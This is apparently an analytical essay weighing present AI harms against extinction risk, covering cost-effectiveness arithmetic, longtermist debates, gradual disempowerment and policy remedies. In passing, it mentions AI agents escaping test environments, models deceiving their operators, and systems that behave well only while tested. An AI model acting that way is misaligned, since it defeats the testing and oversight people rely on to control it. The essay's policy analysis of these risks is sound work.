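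Good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first bracket is scale, the second is tractability (80,000 Hours calls it "solvability"), and the third is neglectedness. The middle terms cancel, leaving good done per dollar.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction from AI is 5 per cent and the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing it. In a world of 8 billion people, removing the whole risk would save 400 million expected lives, meaning the average over possible outcomes. If doubling the spending solved 2 per cent of the problem, the extra $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points and save 8 million expected lives, at $125 each. If the world were already spending $10 billion, achieving the same reduction by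 doubling the spending would cost $1,250 per expected life. In either case, the extra money would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone and would otherwise make no difference.

Governments put a price on such reductions using the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying by one in 10,000, the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies mostly infer the figure from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, and $10 million is a conventional round number. At $10 million per life, the same 0.1-point cut saves 340,000 expected lives among 340 million Americans, worth $3.4 trillion. The results change a great deal if the cut is smaller.

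| Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved among 8 billion people now alive | Value to 340 million Americans | Expected lives saved, with Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | $3.4 trillion | 10 trillion |
| A thousand times smaller | 8,000 | $3.4 billion | 10 billion |
| A million times smaller | 8 | $3.4 million | 10 million |

If each of these cuts costs $1 billion, saving the life of someone now alive costs $125 in the first row, $125,000 in the second and $125 million in the third. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) uses as a benchmark a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. A donor who counts only the living should therefore prefer bed nets unless the $1 billion lowers extinction risk by more than one in 40,000. The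 American government, valuing its citizens at $10 million each, should pay $1 billion for a cut as small as about three in ten million. If 10¹⁶ future lives are also counted, even the cut in the third row costs only $100 per life. Whether future people count therefore matters most when the money reduces the risk very little.

The argument from neglect assumes that people take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar does less good. 80,000 Hours thinks this is normally true, but adds that neglect is a good sign only when others are staying away for bad reasons. Chevalier (2025) describes a plausible bad reason in *Existential AI risk*. A country that pays to prevent extinction protects every other country too, so each government is tempted to let others pay.

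Problems are sometimes neglected for good reason. Few scientists work on stopping ageing, partly because many think it can't be done yet. Companies may also be doing useful safety work for commercial reasons. 80,000 Hours accounts for such indirect effort under tractability rather than neglectedness, since extra money will achieve less where others have already tried the promising ideas.

It also warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to score better than a broad one, as malaria does against "global health". This could bias a comparison of "extinction from AI" with "present harms", because the second is a broad category. A specific problem within it, such as the use of faulty software to accuse people of benefit fraud, might score much better than the category as a whole.

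### Would safe AI take care of the rest?

A further argument for starting with extinction is that a safe superintelligent system could, as Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy suggest, be a "meta-solution" to all the other existential threats. They also suggest that work towards such a system indirectly helps with lesser problems. Work on present harms seems to offer no comparable benefit. A company could, for example, remove all the bias from its hiring software without getting any closer to controlling a system more capable than its engineers.

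Richards and his co-authors claimed the opposite, that solving present problems helps to prevent extinction but not the reverse. Both claims are predictions with little evidence behind them. The one about safe AI looks most convincing for problems that people don't know how to solve, such as many diseases. Plenty of present harms aren't like that. The Dutch tax authority, for example, could have stopped accusing innocent families without any scientific advance. A very capable system that reliably obeyed its owners would help whomever its owners chose, and it might make those owners too powerful to challenge. It would also come too late for people whom today's systems are harming, and nobody knows how long it would take. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy themselves deny that anyone has to choose between the two kinds of risk.

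### Counting only people who are alive now

Appeals to future generations can justify too much. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that if the absence of future people would be an overwhelming loss, a government should accept extreme sacrifices today for a tiny reduction in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, fill underground colonies with people trained to rebuild civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to fund all this. Because voters would remove such a government, Shulman and Thornley conclude that democracies can't use the argument as a guide, and they try to show that democracies don't need it.

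They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. World population will stay below nine billion for the decade, so if such a catastrophe happened, an American's chance of dying in it would be at least five in nine. The package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only at the end, and they discount the benefit by 7 per cent a year. The discounted benefit is still $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans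 who are already alive.

This is a good argument for the package, but AI is a small part of it. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance out of about $320 billion in itemised costs, and most of the rest goes on pandemics. They estimated the cut of 0.1 points by judgement rather than with a model.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to AI alone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than America's annual GDP per person. In his model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers: the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. His cautious figures of 0.01, 1 per cent and 180 give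 a ratio of 1.8 per cent. In his main scenario, the risk is 1 per cent and about ten years away, and spending could in principle eliminate half of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. For comparison, he puts the economic cost of America's response to Covid-19 at about 4 per cent of GDP.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, even with no weight on future generations. But in a third of the runs, the best level was zero. This happens, for instance, if money can eliminate only a tenth of the risk and the rest of the main scenario stays the same. Even a serious risk justifies spending only if somebody knows how to reduce it.

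Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly, but what governments spend on asteroids makes her doubt that they treat extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. She roughly estimates that American efforts costing $3 billion lowered the country's ten-year risk of a fatal strike by about 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure she takes from Jones. Voters don't seem to object to the programme, since only 9 per cent in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not do this work. Voters may care less about extinction than the sum implies, or find very small risks hard to judge. Richards and his co-authors used low spending on asteroids as a reason for calm about AI, but it could equally mean that governments spend too little on both.

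All these calculations rest on rough estimates of risk. Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates don't have to be accurate, as long as the true figures are above some low value. On their most cautious assumptions, the package would justify its cost if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Price adds that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that people have to use rough judgements whenever doing nothing is itself a choice.

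These replies are persuasive about the size of the danger but less persuasive about the effect of the money, which could even increase the danger. If fear of dangerous AI helped to start OpenAI, as Seymour reports, then an effort to prevent a catastrophe can also bring it closer. The larger the possible catastrophe, the greater both the harm from such a mistake and the benefit from a success.

Leaving out future people also changes the conclusion. A disaster that kills five billion people is then more than 60 per cent as bad as one that kills all eight billion, so most of the gap between Parfit's two wars disappears. And under a cost-benefit test, a government should fund every measure whose benefits exceed its costs, which could include a rule against discriminatory software, so the test doesn't put any one risk first.

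### Does a safer century lead to a safer future?

People who do count future generations face a different difficulty. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a change in the total risk over a billion years, which makes it much harder to achieve than it sounds. For humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to fall to about two in a million. Many longtermists, who are especially concerned with the distant future, put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. Bostrom's improvement would therefore require cutting the risk per century roughly a hundred-thousandfold and keeping it that low for ten million centuries, most of which nobody alive today can influence.

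In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a simple model from Ord to calculate the value of reducing extinction risk in this century alone. In the model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 per cent, surviving this century is worth five centuries on average, counting this one. Halving this century's risk adds a 10 per cent chance of those five, a gain of half a century. If the risk is 2 per cent, surviving is worth fifty centuries, but halving the risk adds only a 1 per cent chance of those, so the gain is still half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century in either case.

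The result surprises people because a higher risk usually makes prevention more valuable, but here it also shortens the future that prevention protects. Higher risk has the same effect when Thorstad assumes that later centuries are more valuable. If their value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth nearly 50,000 times as much as the present century when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only 4.5 times as much when it is 20 per cent.

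Other dangers matter for the same reason, since people saved from one catastrophe may die in the next. Thorstad reworked a published estimate of the cost of preventing pandemics. In one of its three models, saving a year of life cost between $18 and $50. When he assumed a total existential risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

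Thorstad thinks the best reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If risk falls to 0.1 per cent per century once this century is over, surviving this century is worth a thousand centuries, and lowering its risk by one percentage point is worth ten. If risk instead stays at 20 per cent per century, the same reduction is worth a twentieth of a century. Thorstad doesn't think the hypothesis is well supported. But it fits closely with the idea of safe AI as a meta-solution, because a system that protected people from pandemics, wars and other AI systems is one of the few things that might lower every later risk at once. Someone who doubts that AI could do this has less reason to expect risk to fall and stay low.

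*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks nobody should be nearly certain either way about whether humanity will last a billion years. Even a 1 per cent probability of the time of perils in the example triples the value of lowering this century's risk by a percentage point, and the effect is much greater if later risk falls further. Defenders can also assume a larger future population. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* mentions an estimate of 10⁵² future people, which makes a correction of a few orders of magnitude look minor. But the more defenders rely on numbers of that size, the more their argument depends on a small chance of an enormous benefit, which brings back the worry about Pascal's mugging.

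Thorstad's models do little to weaken the case based only on benefits to people alive today. The benefits Shulman and Thornley describe come within those people's lifetimes, whatever happens in later centuries.

### Survival, or a better future?

Some longtermists now question whether survival should be the main goal even for people who share their values. Under Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, anyone who cares equally about all generations should make reducing existential risk their sole priority. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless, an assumption that Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls "Dichotomy". If many likely futures fall between these extremes, people can also do a lot of good by improving a mediocre one.

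The philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought had made a similar case in a 2025 series of essays called *Better Futures*. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and would achieve 30 per cent of its potential value if it did, the expected value is 27 per cent of the maximum. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.3 points to that, while raising the share of value achieved by one point adds 0.9. The second gain is worth three times as much, but the calculation does not show which is easier to achieve. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how good a distant future would be, let alone improve it by 1 per cent.

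Defenders of maxipok can answer that survivors may still improve a mediocre world, which is impossible after extinction. This holds only while the survivors are free to change course. If a small group used AI to make its own rule permanent, everyone else might survive but be unable to change it. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers the worst outcomes of this kind, since it includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, so the dispute is about futures that are tolerable and lasting but much worse than they needed to be.

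MacAskill's argument gives longtermists a reason to care who controls AI and which institutions can restrain those who do, even when no one's survival is at stake. It doesn't make present harms the top priority, because under it they still matter mainly for their effects on the long-term future.

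## The case that the concerns can be pursued together

Some people who want to pursue both concerns argue that present harms can add substantially to the risk of a catastrophe. If they are right, even someone who cares about present harms only for their effect on humanity's survival has a reason to work on them. Others point out that certain measures would reduce both kinds of harm even if neither caused the other. A more political argument is that people who will never agree about extinction can still agree on what governments should do next. These three arguments are independent and have different weaknesses.

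### From false videos to a failed response

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord defines an existential risk factor as something that would not itself destroy humanity's future but makes such a disaster more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one. War between great powers is the usual example. It might not threaten the species, but it could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons.

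Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, propose that AI already adds to existential risk, even without AGI. Rivalry between states over AI could raise the chance of nuclear war and tempt developers to skip safety work. Automated surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. AI could also leave the public too misinformed and divided to deal with a pandemic. This last pathway has at least four steps, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

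Recommender systems, the AI that chooses what people see on social media, favour posts that hold attention, and posts that make people angry do that well. AI can also generate convincing fake video and audio, which lets a politician caught on a genuine recording dismiss it as fake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". There is good evidence that people exploit recommender systems. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran online influence campaigns, used features of Facebook's feed to assemble large groups of like-minded users, then gradually primed them to accept disinformation. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also note that successful campaigns have relied chiefly on "cheap fakes", which need little or no AI. They infer that better fakes could manipulate people on a wide scale. However, people may believe whatever suits them, however crude the forgery,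 in which case better fakes would add little.

The false content then has to reduce trust in institutions. The evidence for this step is weaker, because gathering an audience for false stories doesn't show that the stories changed anyone's mind. The people who join may already distrust the government. In *Apocalypse Now and Then*, the novelist Arundhati Roy (2026) describes a more everyday distrust, in which professors doubt their students' essays and publishers inspect new writers like detectives, and imagines the same loss of certainty spreading to "a whole species". But a professor who doubts an essay may still trust the health ministry.

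The argument also requires that distrust weaken the response to an outbreak. Quarantines, masks and vaccines work only if enough people cooperate, and during the Covid-19 pandemic conspiracy theories about vaccines spread widely on social media. These theories plausibly led to deaths. But rumours about vaccines are almost as old as vaccination, so we can't tell from the pandemic how much of the harm was due to AI.

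The final link, from a bad response to extinction or permanent collapse, is conjecture. Many countries handled Covid-19 poorly, and humanity came nowhere near extinction. For a bad response to lead to either outcome, the disease would have to be far deadlier but still one that public cooperation could stop. People might also cooperate more readily with a government they distrusted if the disease frightened them enough.

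A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the probability can shrink along such a chain. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance this century of a disease that could end humanity, and that public cooperation would decide the outcome in one such case out of ten. Suppose also that AI raises the chance of cooperation failing by three percentage points. AI then adds 3 in 100,000 to the risk of extinction. That is 240,000 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people, but only about a thirtieth of the reduction in risk that Shulman and Thornley expected from their package. Ordinary pandemics are also far more likely than one that could end humanity, so most of the reason to protect public trust may have nothing to do with extinction.

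Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their proposal a hypothesis. Their pathways show how present-day AI could raise existential risk, but they don't try to estimate its net effect. The same technology that spreads a rumour about a vaccine might also help scientists design the vaccine.

### Collapse without a decisive moment

People usually picture an AI catastrophe as a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Ord even includes this in his definition of existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this "decisive" risk and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

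If accumulative risk is serious, the common division between existential risks and other AI harms is wrong. In a 2023 interview with CNN, Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not regard as "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, some of Gebru's concerns could be early stages of the catastrophe Hinton fears.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040, in which a weakened society succumbs to an attack that a healthier one might have survived. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political resistance has kept a universal basic income too small to make up for the losses. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices give criminals a way into networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down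 power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too distrusted to restore order and can't cooperate with one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but not that the damage would be permanent. Connections also help countries recover, since those that escape the worst can send food, equipment and expertise to the rest.

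She also answers the complaint that the theory involves too many interacting causes to be usable. She thinks this complexity is realistic and that governments can use it to decide what to monitor. But she accepts that nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability of this kind of collapse or where the dangerous thresholds lie, and she calls for computer simulations to develop the idea. She sees no inherent reason to think accumulative risk is less plausible than decisive risk. That may be right, but accumulative risk is equally hard to test, so her argument won't do much to reassure people who doubt the evidence for a sudden AI takeover.

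*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that needs no final shock. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. For over a century, roughly 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, which gives workers money to spend and governments a reason to keep them educated and productive. Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, economies and governments would depend less on people.

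States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxing their citizens, which can make it easier to ignore what their citizens want. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly, and it could have automated security forces to protect it.

For a long time this might look like success. GDP could grow quickly and public services could improve while people's say in how society worked declined. In the worst version, AI-run businesses eventually outbid people for land and energy, until many people can't afford necessities. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that refuses to automate loses business to one that does, and companies that profit from automation can spend some of their profits lobbying against limits.

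Of all these accounts, gradual disempowerment connects most directly to a present harm, because its mechanism is the displacement of human work. Someone worried about lost wages and someone worried about humanity's future would be watching the same statistics, though they might disagree about what to do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends managing the risk partly by ensuring that people's economic needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who depend on payments from the state have less power over it, so redistribution could relieve poverty and weaken democracy at once. They still suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps because the economic incentive to get round them would be strong.

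Their argument also poses a problem for people who prioritize extinction risk. Much of the technical work on that risk tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend, but in this scenario people could lose control of their society even if every system did so. Kulveit and colleagues say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe societies sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, and feedback loops that only make things worse. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, and that the results differ from place to place. For example, the European Union's worker protections might soften the loss of jobs, while the Chinese Communist Party could slow deployment by decree.

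This is a better criticism of the 2040 scenario than of gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist. They answer that countries and companies that hold back will fall behind those that don't. The main question is whether competition is that strong, and events so far don't settle it. The proposal by Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligent AI shows that opposition exists, but not that it will succeed. Jedlička also doesn't think resistance makes the future safe, because people who expect superintelligence may fight over it, perhaps violently, before anyone has built it.

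### If every harm is a risk factor

The causal argument becomes too broad if anything that makes a catastrophe slightly more likely is a risk factor. Almost every harm would then qualify, so the label couldn't help anyone choose among them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include the electricity used to train AI models, and cite an estimate that training one language model emitted 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. The world emits more than 35 billion tonnes a year, so that model's share was less than one part in a hundred million. AI's total emissions are far larger, but the definition would cover even that one model.

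Kasirzadeh avoids the extreme version by saying that not all social risks have existential implications, and her scenario uses only those that could damage whole systems. But ranking those risks would require estimating how much each one adds to the danger, as in the pandemic example, and most of the estimates would be guesses.

Such a ranking would also place some present harms far above others. Mass surveillance, disinformation and the loss of most paid work would probably come near the top. A biased system for allocating health care would come near the bottom, because it can ruin lives without making extinction noticeably more likely. Someone who accepts only the causal argument has little reason to fix it. People who put present harms first want it fixed because it wrongs patients, and many would resent having to show that it threatened civilisation before anyone paid attention. The causal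 argument therefore gives the two camps common ground on only some harms.

### Remedies for both

Some measures would help with both present harms and catastrophic risks, even if the first never led to the second. Bristow and colleagues find that the two camps support many of the same policy proposals, and that both worry that design flaws become harder to reverse once developers have built on them. Five measures are possible examples of this overlap.

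| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophic or existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Finds software that discriminates or wrongly flags people for fraud | Finds systems that can help to make weapons or evade controls |
| Incident reporting | Reveals a pattern in errors that look isolated to each victim | Spreads the lessons of near misses, such as agents escaping a test environment |
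| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff report bias or misuse of private data | Lets staff report that a laboratory has skipped safety checks |
| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Gives companies a reason to prevent very large accidents |
| Interpretability | Shows whether a model relies on race or on a stand-in for it | Might show whether a model is deceiving its operators |

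Kasirzadeh gives interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, as an example of a method that has moved from one field to the other. Social risks such as unfair decisions first led researchers to want models that people could understand. Researchers working on existential risk now use a related approach, examining the internal mechanisms of neural networks. The appeal is similar in both cases. A hospital needs to know if its software is predicting a patient's spending rather than health, and a laboratory needs to know what a much more capable system is trying to do. In a resignation post quoted by Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind".

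The same post shows a gap in whistleblower protection. A comment in Fortune described the post as "broad ideas-based, not specific company wrongdoing". A law that protects only people who report lawbreaking would do little for an employee who thinks the whole industry's legal activities are too dangerous, though it would do more for one who found that a company had concealed biased test results. To cover both, legislators would have to protect warnings about serious danger as well as reports of lawbreaking, and decide how much evidence of danger to require.

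Independent tests for different AI risks also have less in common than they appear to. Testing for discrimination involves comparing how a system treats different groups, and auditors usually want to publish the results so that the people affected can complain. Auditors need biologists to test whether a system could help someone make a biological weapon, and they have good reason to keep the details secret. The two audits mostly share legal and institutional requirements: a right of access to the system, independence from the company, and the power to make the company act on the findings. These are hard to win from companies, so sharing them is worth a lot, but the testing would still need separate staff.

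Measures that work on today's systems may fail on stronger ones, depending partly on whether the risk is decisive or accumulative. Incident reports and liability depend on something going wrong first. They suit accumulative risk well, because it consists of many smaller failures that people can learn from. Against a sudden catastrophe, they help only if smaller accidents of the same kind come first and somebody takes them seriously. Liability is also limited because no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions, so beyond some point the threat of a lawsuit doesn't grow with the size of the harm.

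Testing and interpretability can work before anything goes wrong, but a capable enough system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Researchers might also learn to explain a hiring model's decisions without being able to explain those of a superintelligent system. If officials treated a passed test as proof of safety, the shared measure could do harm.

Stix and Maas are more hopeful in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They acknowledge that future AI may differ so much from current systems that today's research and rules no longer fit, but they think this worry is often overstated. For instance, a rule requiring companies to give inspectors access doesn't assume any particular kind of AI. That is a reasonable defence of general powers, but a weaker defence of the technical methods inspectors would have to use.

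Kasirzadeh wants two sets of institutions because she doesn't think one would be enough. The first would centralise control of the most advanced AI, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. The second would be a network of bodies watching particular sectors for accumulating damage, as financial regulators watch for trouble spreading between banks. The two would share information. This plan would address both concerns at once, but it would mean paying for two systems of oversight.

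### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh hoped to persuade researchers working on near-term problems and those working on long-term ones that each group's problems were relevant to the other's. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, also sees the two sets of concerns as complementary.

Stix and Maas make a more modest proposal based on an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. This suits urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon. Governments with very different philosophies used this approach to adopt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

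For AI, they suggest four areas where it might work:

- Norms for publishing research that others could misuse. One side worries about criminals and disinformation, the other about who might eventually get hold of advanced AI.
- International rules on military AI, where campaigners from both sides had already worked together for years.
- Protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation, since a society that can't agree on facts will handle any crisis badly.
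- Limits on using AI to shape what people see and believe. For one side, this is a matter of privacy and autonomy today. The other also fears that a future government could use such tools to make its own values permanent.

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* shows how the same approach can work in an argument. In the subtitle, the magazine sets extinction aside with the words "Whether or not it will bring about our extinction", says AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm, and asks why society gives private companies so much power over the future. Readers can share that objection without having a view on superintelligence. Roy's essay, published in October 2026, also discusses both present harm to students and writers and the fate of the species, though Roy treats them as a single process.

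Stix and Maas use three historical cases to argue that a field benefits from unity. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel over nanotechnology hardened into two irreconcilable positions, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. By contrast, biologists at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on common standards for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. And from the 1950s, a community of technical and social scientists campaigned against missile defences, and their campaign helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them.

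Three selected cases can't establish a general rule. The successful cases are also imperfect precedents for the proposal, because the participants seem to have agreed on much more than the measure itself. The campaigners against missile defences, for example, spread a shared theory of how nuclear deterrence worked. The two sides in the AI dispute have no such shared theory, so the human rights declaration is the closer precedent.

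There is still a good case for working together. Stix and Maas fear that politicians who see researchers quarrelling will treat them as rival interest groups and discount them all. Bristow and colleagues add that when people's opinions on every issue line up with their camp, there are fewer "surprising validators", people who can explain one side to the other. For example, a campaigner against biased policing who also supports strict tests for advanced AI may persuade other campaigners more effectively than AI safety researchers could.

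Stix and Maas acknowledge that these agreements can fail in three ways. The partners haven't discussed the limits of their agreement, so it can break down suddenly when AI changes. If they settle quickly on one policy, they may cut short a discussion that would have led both of them to a better one. They may also end up agreeing only on words. "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything, unlike a certification scheme with named tests. A vague agreement is the worst outcome because it discourages debate about principles and produces no policy.

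Writing both concerns into one law, as some legislatures have done, doesn't remove the problem. If the two groups persuade a government to create a testing agency, the agency then has to hire people, and an expert on employment discrimination can't do the job of an expert on biological weapons. Each group will then appeal to the reasons that the agreement allowed it to leave aside. Bristow and colleagues trace many of the groups' other quarrels, including those over how to divide resources, to their disagreement about whether AI could escape human control. The groups could bargain over fixed shares of the budget without resolving that disagreement, but the shares would then reflect each group's influence, which may have little to do with how much good its work would do.

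## The case that the real conflict is between remedies

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that people who set present harms against extinction are usually arguing about the wrong pair of risks. He sees a much harder conflict between two dangers of advanced AI: a few people might use it to seize or keep power, or nobody might be able to control it. Measures that reduce one of these dangers tend to worsen the other, and a society has to avoid both. He accepts that anyone with a fixed budget has to choose between present harms and extinction, and that some quick fixes for today's systems would stop working on stronger ones. Otherwise, he expects a measure against either of those risks to help with the other or make no difference to it.

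Suppose a government fears that someone will build a system that escapes human control. It could allow only one closely guarded laboratory to develop the most advanced AI, but whoever commanded that laboratory would have a tool no rival could match. If the government fears that outcome more, it could give everyone access, but then nobody could recall the technology if it proved dangerous. Mowshowitz complains that people often plan only to prevent one bad scenario and end up in the opposite one. Those who worry most about the wrong leader or country winning, for example, tend to assume that the winner could make the AI obey.

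His claim about present harms is less well supported than his claim about power. Gebru and colleagues counted concentrated power among the harms already happening, so for anyone who agrees with them, some measures against extinction do worsen a present harm. For those people, the conflict between remedies is also a conflict between the two old camps.

### Target risks and countervailing risks

Regulators met this problem long before AI. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) used case studies to argue that American efforts to reduce health and environmental risks kept creating new ones. They call the risk a regulator sets out to reduce the "target risk", and a risk that the same measure increases a "countervailing risk". Airbags, for example, save adults in crashes, but early models killed some children and small adults. Carmakers later made airbags less forceful, and safety campaigns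 told parents to seat children in the back. Graham and Wiener call a change that lowers both risks a "risk-superior" move.

A countervailing risk doesn't by itself make a measure a bad idea. Suppose a licensing law lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 5 to 4 per cent but raises the chance that a small group seizes lasting power from 2 to 2.3 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad and can't both happen, the law lowers the total risk by 0.7 percentage points. If it raised the chance of a power seizure to 3.5 per cent instead, it would do more harm than good. Nobody has reliable figures like these for AI. Opponents of a rule can nearly always think of some harmful side effect, but side effects can also be good, so an analyst who looks only for bad ones will be biased against acting.

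### One remedy under two forecasts

Arvind Narayanan, who had already given up the distraction argument, applied this kind of reasoning to AI policy with Sayash Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as organisations slowly learn to use it, while people remain in control. Others expect a superintelligent system that might escape control. Policymakers can't be sure which forecast is right, and a defence suited to one could make matters worse if the other is right.

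Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is nonproliferation, the use of licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models to limit who can get powerful AI. If superintelligence is coming, this is attractive because governments can watch a handful of developers. If AI is a normal technology, the greater danger comes from people using it for their own ends, such as terrorism or exploiting workers and customers. Restrictions would then protect the leading companies and leave everyone else with less power to resist them. Making AI widely available spreads power and equips defenders, but it could also release a system that nobody can control.

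They doubt that compromise would solve this. A half-strict licensing law, for example, might entrench large companies and still fail to contain a superintelligence. Like AlgorithmWatch, they distrust forecasters' probabilities of AI catastrophe, so they also reject using those probabilities to weigh the options. They therefore favour policies that would help, or at least do no harm, under either forecast, and that people with different values could accept.

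They therefore argue for resilience, a society's ability to limit damage when something goes wrong. Their proposals include early warning systems, better defences for critical infrastructure and protection for the free press, as well as remedies that both camps already support, such as incident reporting. To guard against biological weapons, they would have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker whether the instructions came from an AI model or a textbook.

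*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that nonproliferation would also be extremely hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, yet limiting their spread still took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no such bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and those available to everyone at a few months at most. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict the release of open-weight models and access to capable hosted ones, and they ask whether it would then restrict researchers' movements too. Even with all these restrictions, a single cheaper training method could make them ineffective.

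One of their recommendations is hard to reconcile with their test. They want governments to promote competition, including through open model releases, while admitting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They propose proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a change of course would affect only later models. By contrast, a legislature can repeal a licensing law, although companies that grew powerful under it might fight the repeal.

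People who expect superintelligence also reply that monitoring and ordinary security would not be enough to protect against it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and soon become far more capable than people. It agrees that such measures are useful while systems are near human level, partly because they buy time. But a strong password and a spam filter protect someone from common criminals, not from a determined intelligence service, so spy agencies also try to make sure that none of their own staff work for the enemy. The paper argues that a society with superintelligent systems would likewise need systems that had no wish to harm it.

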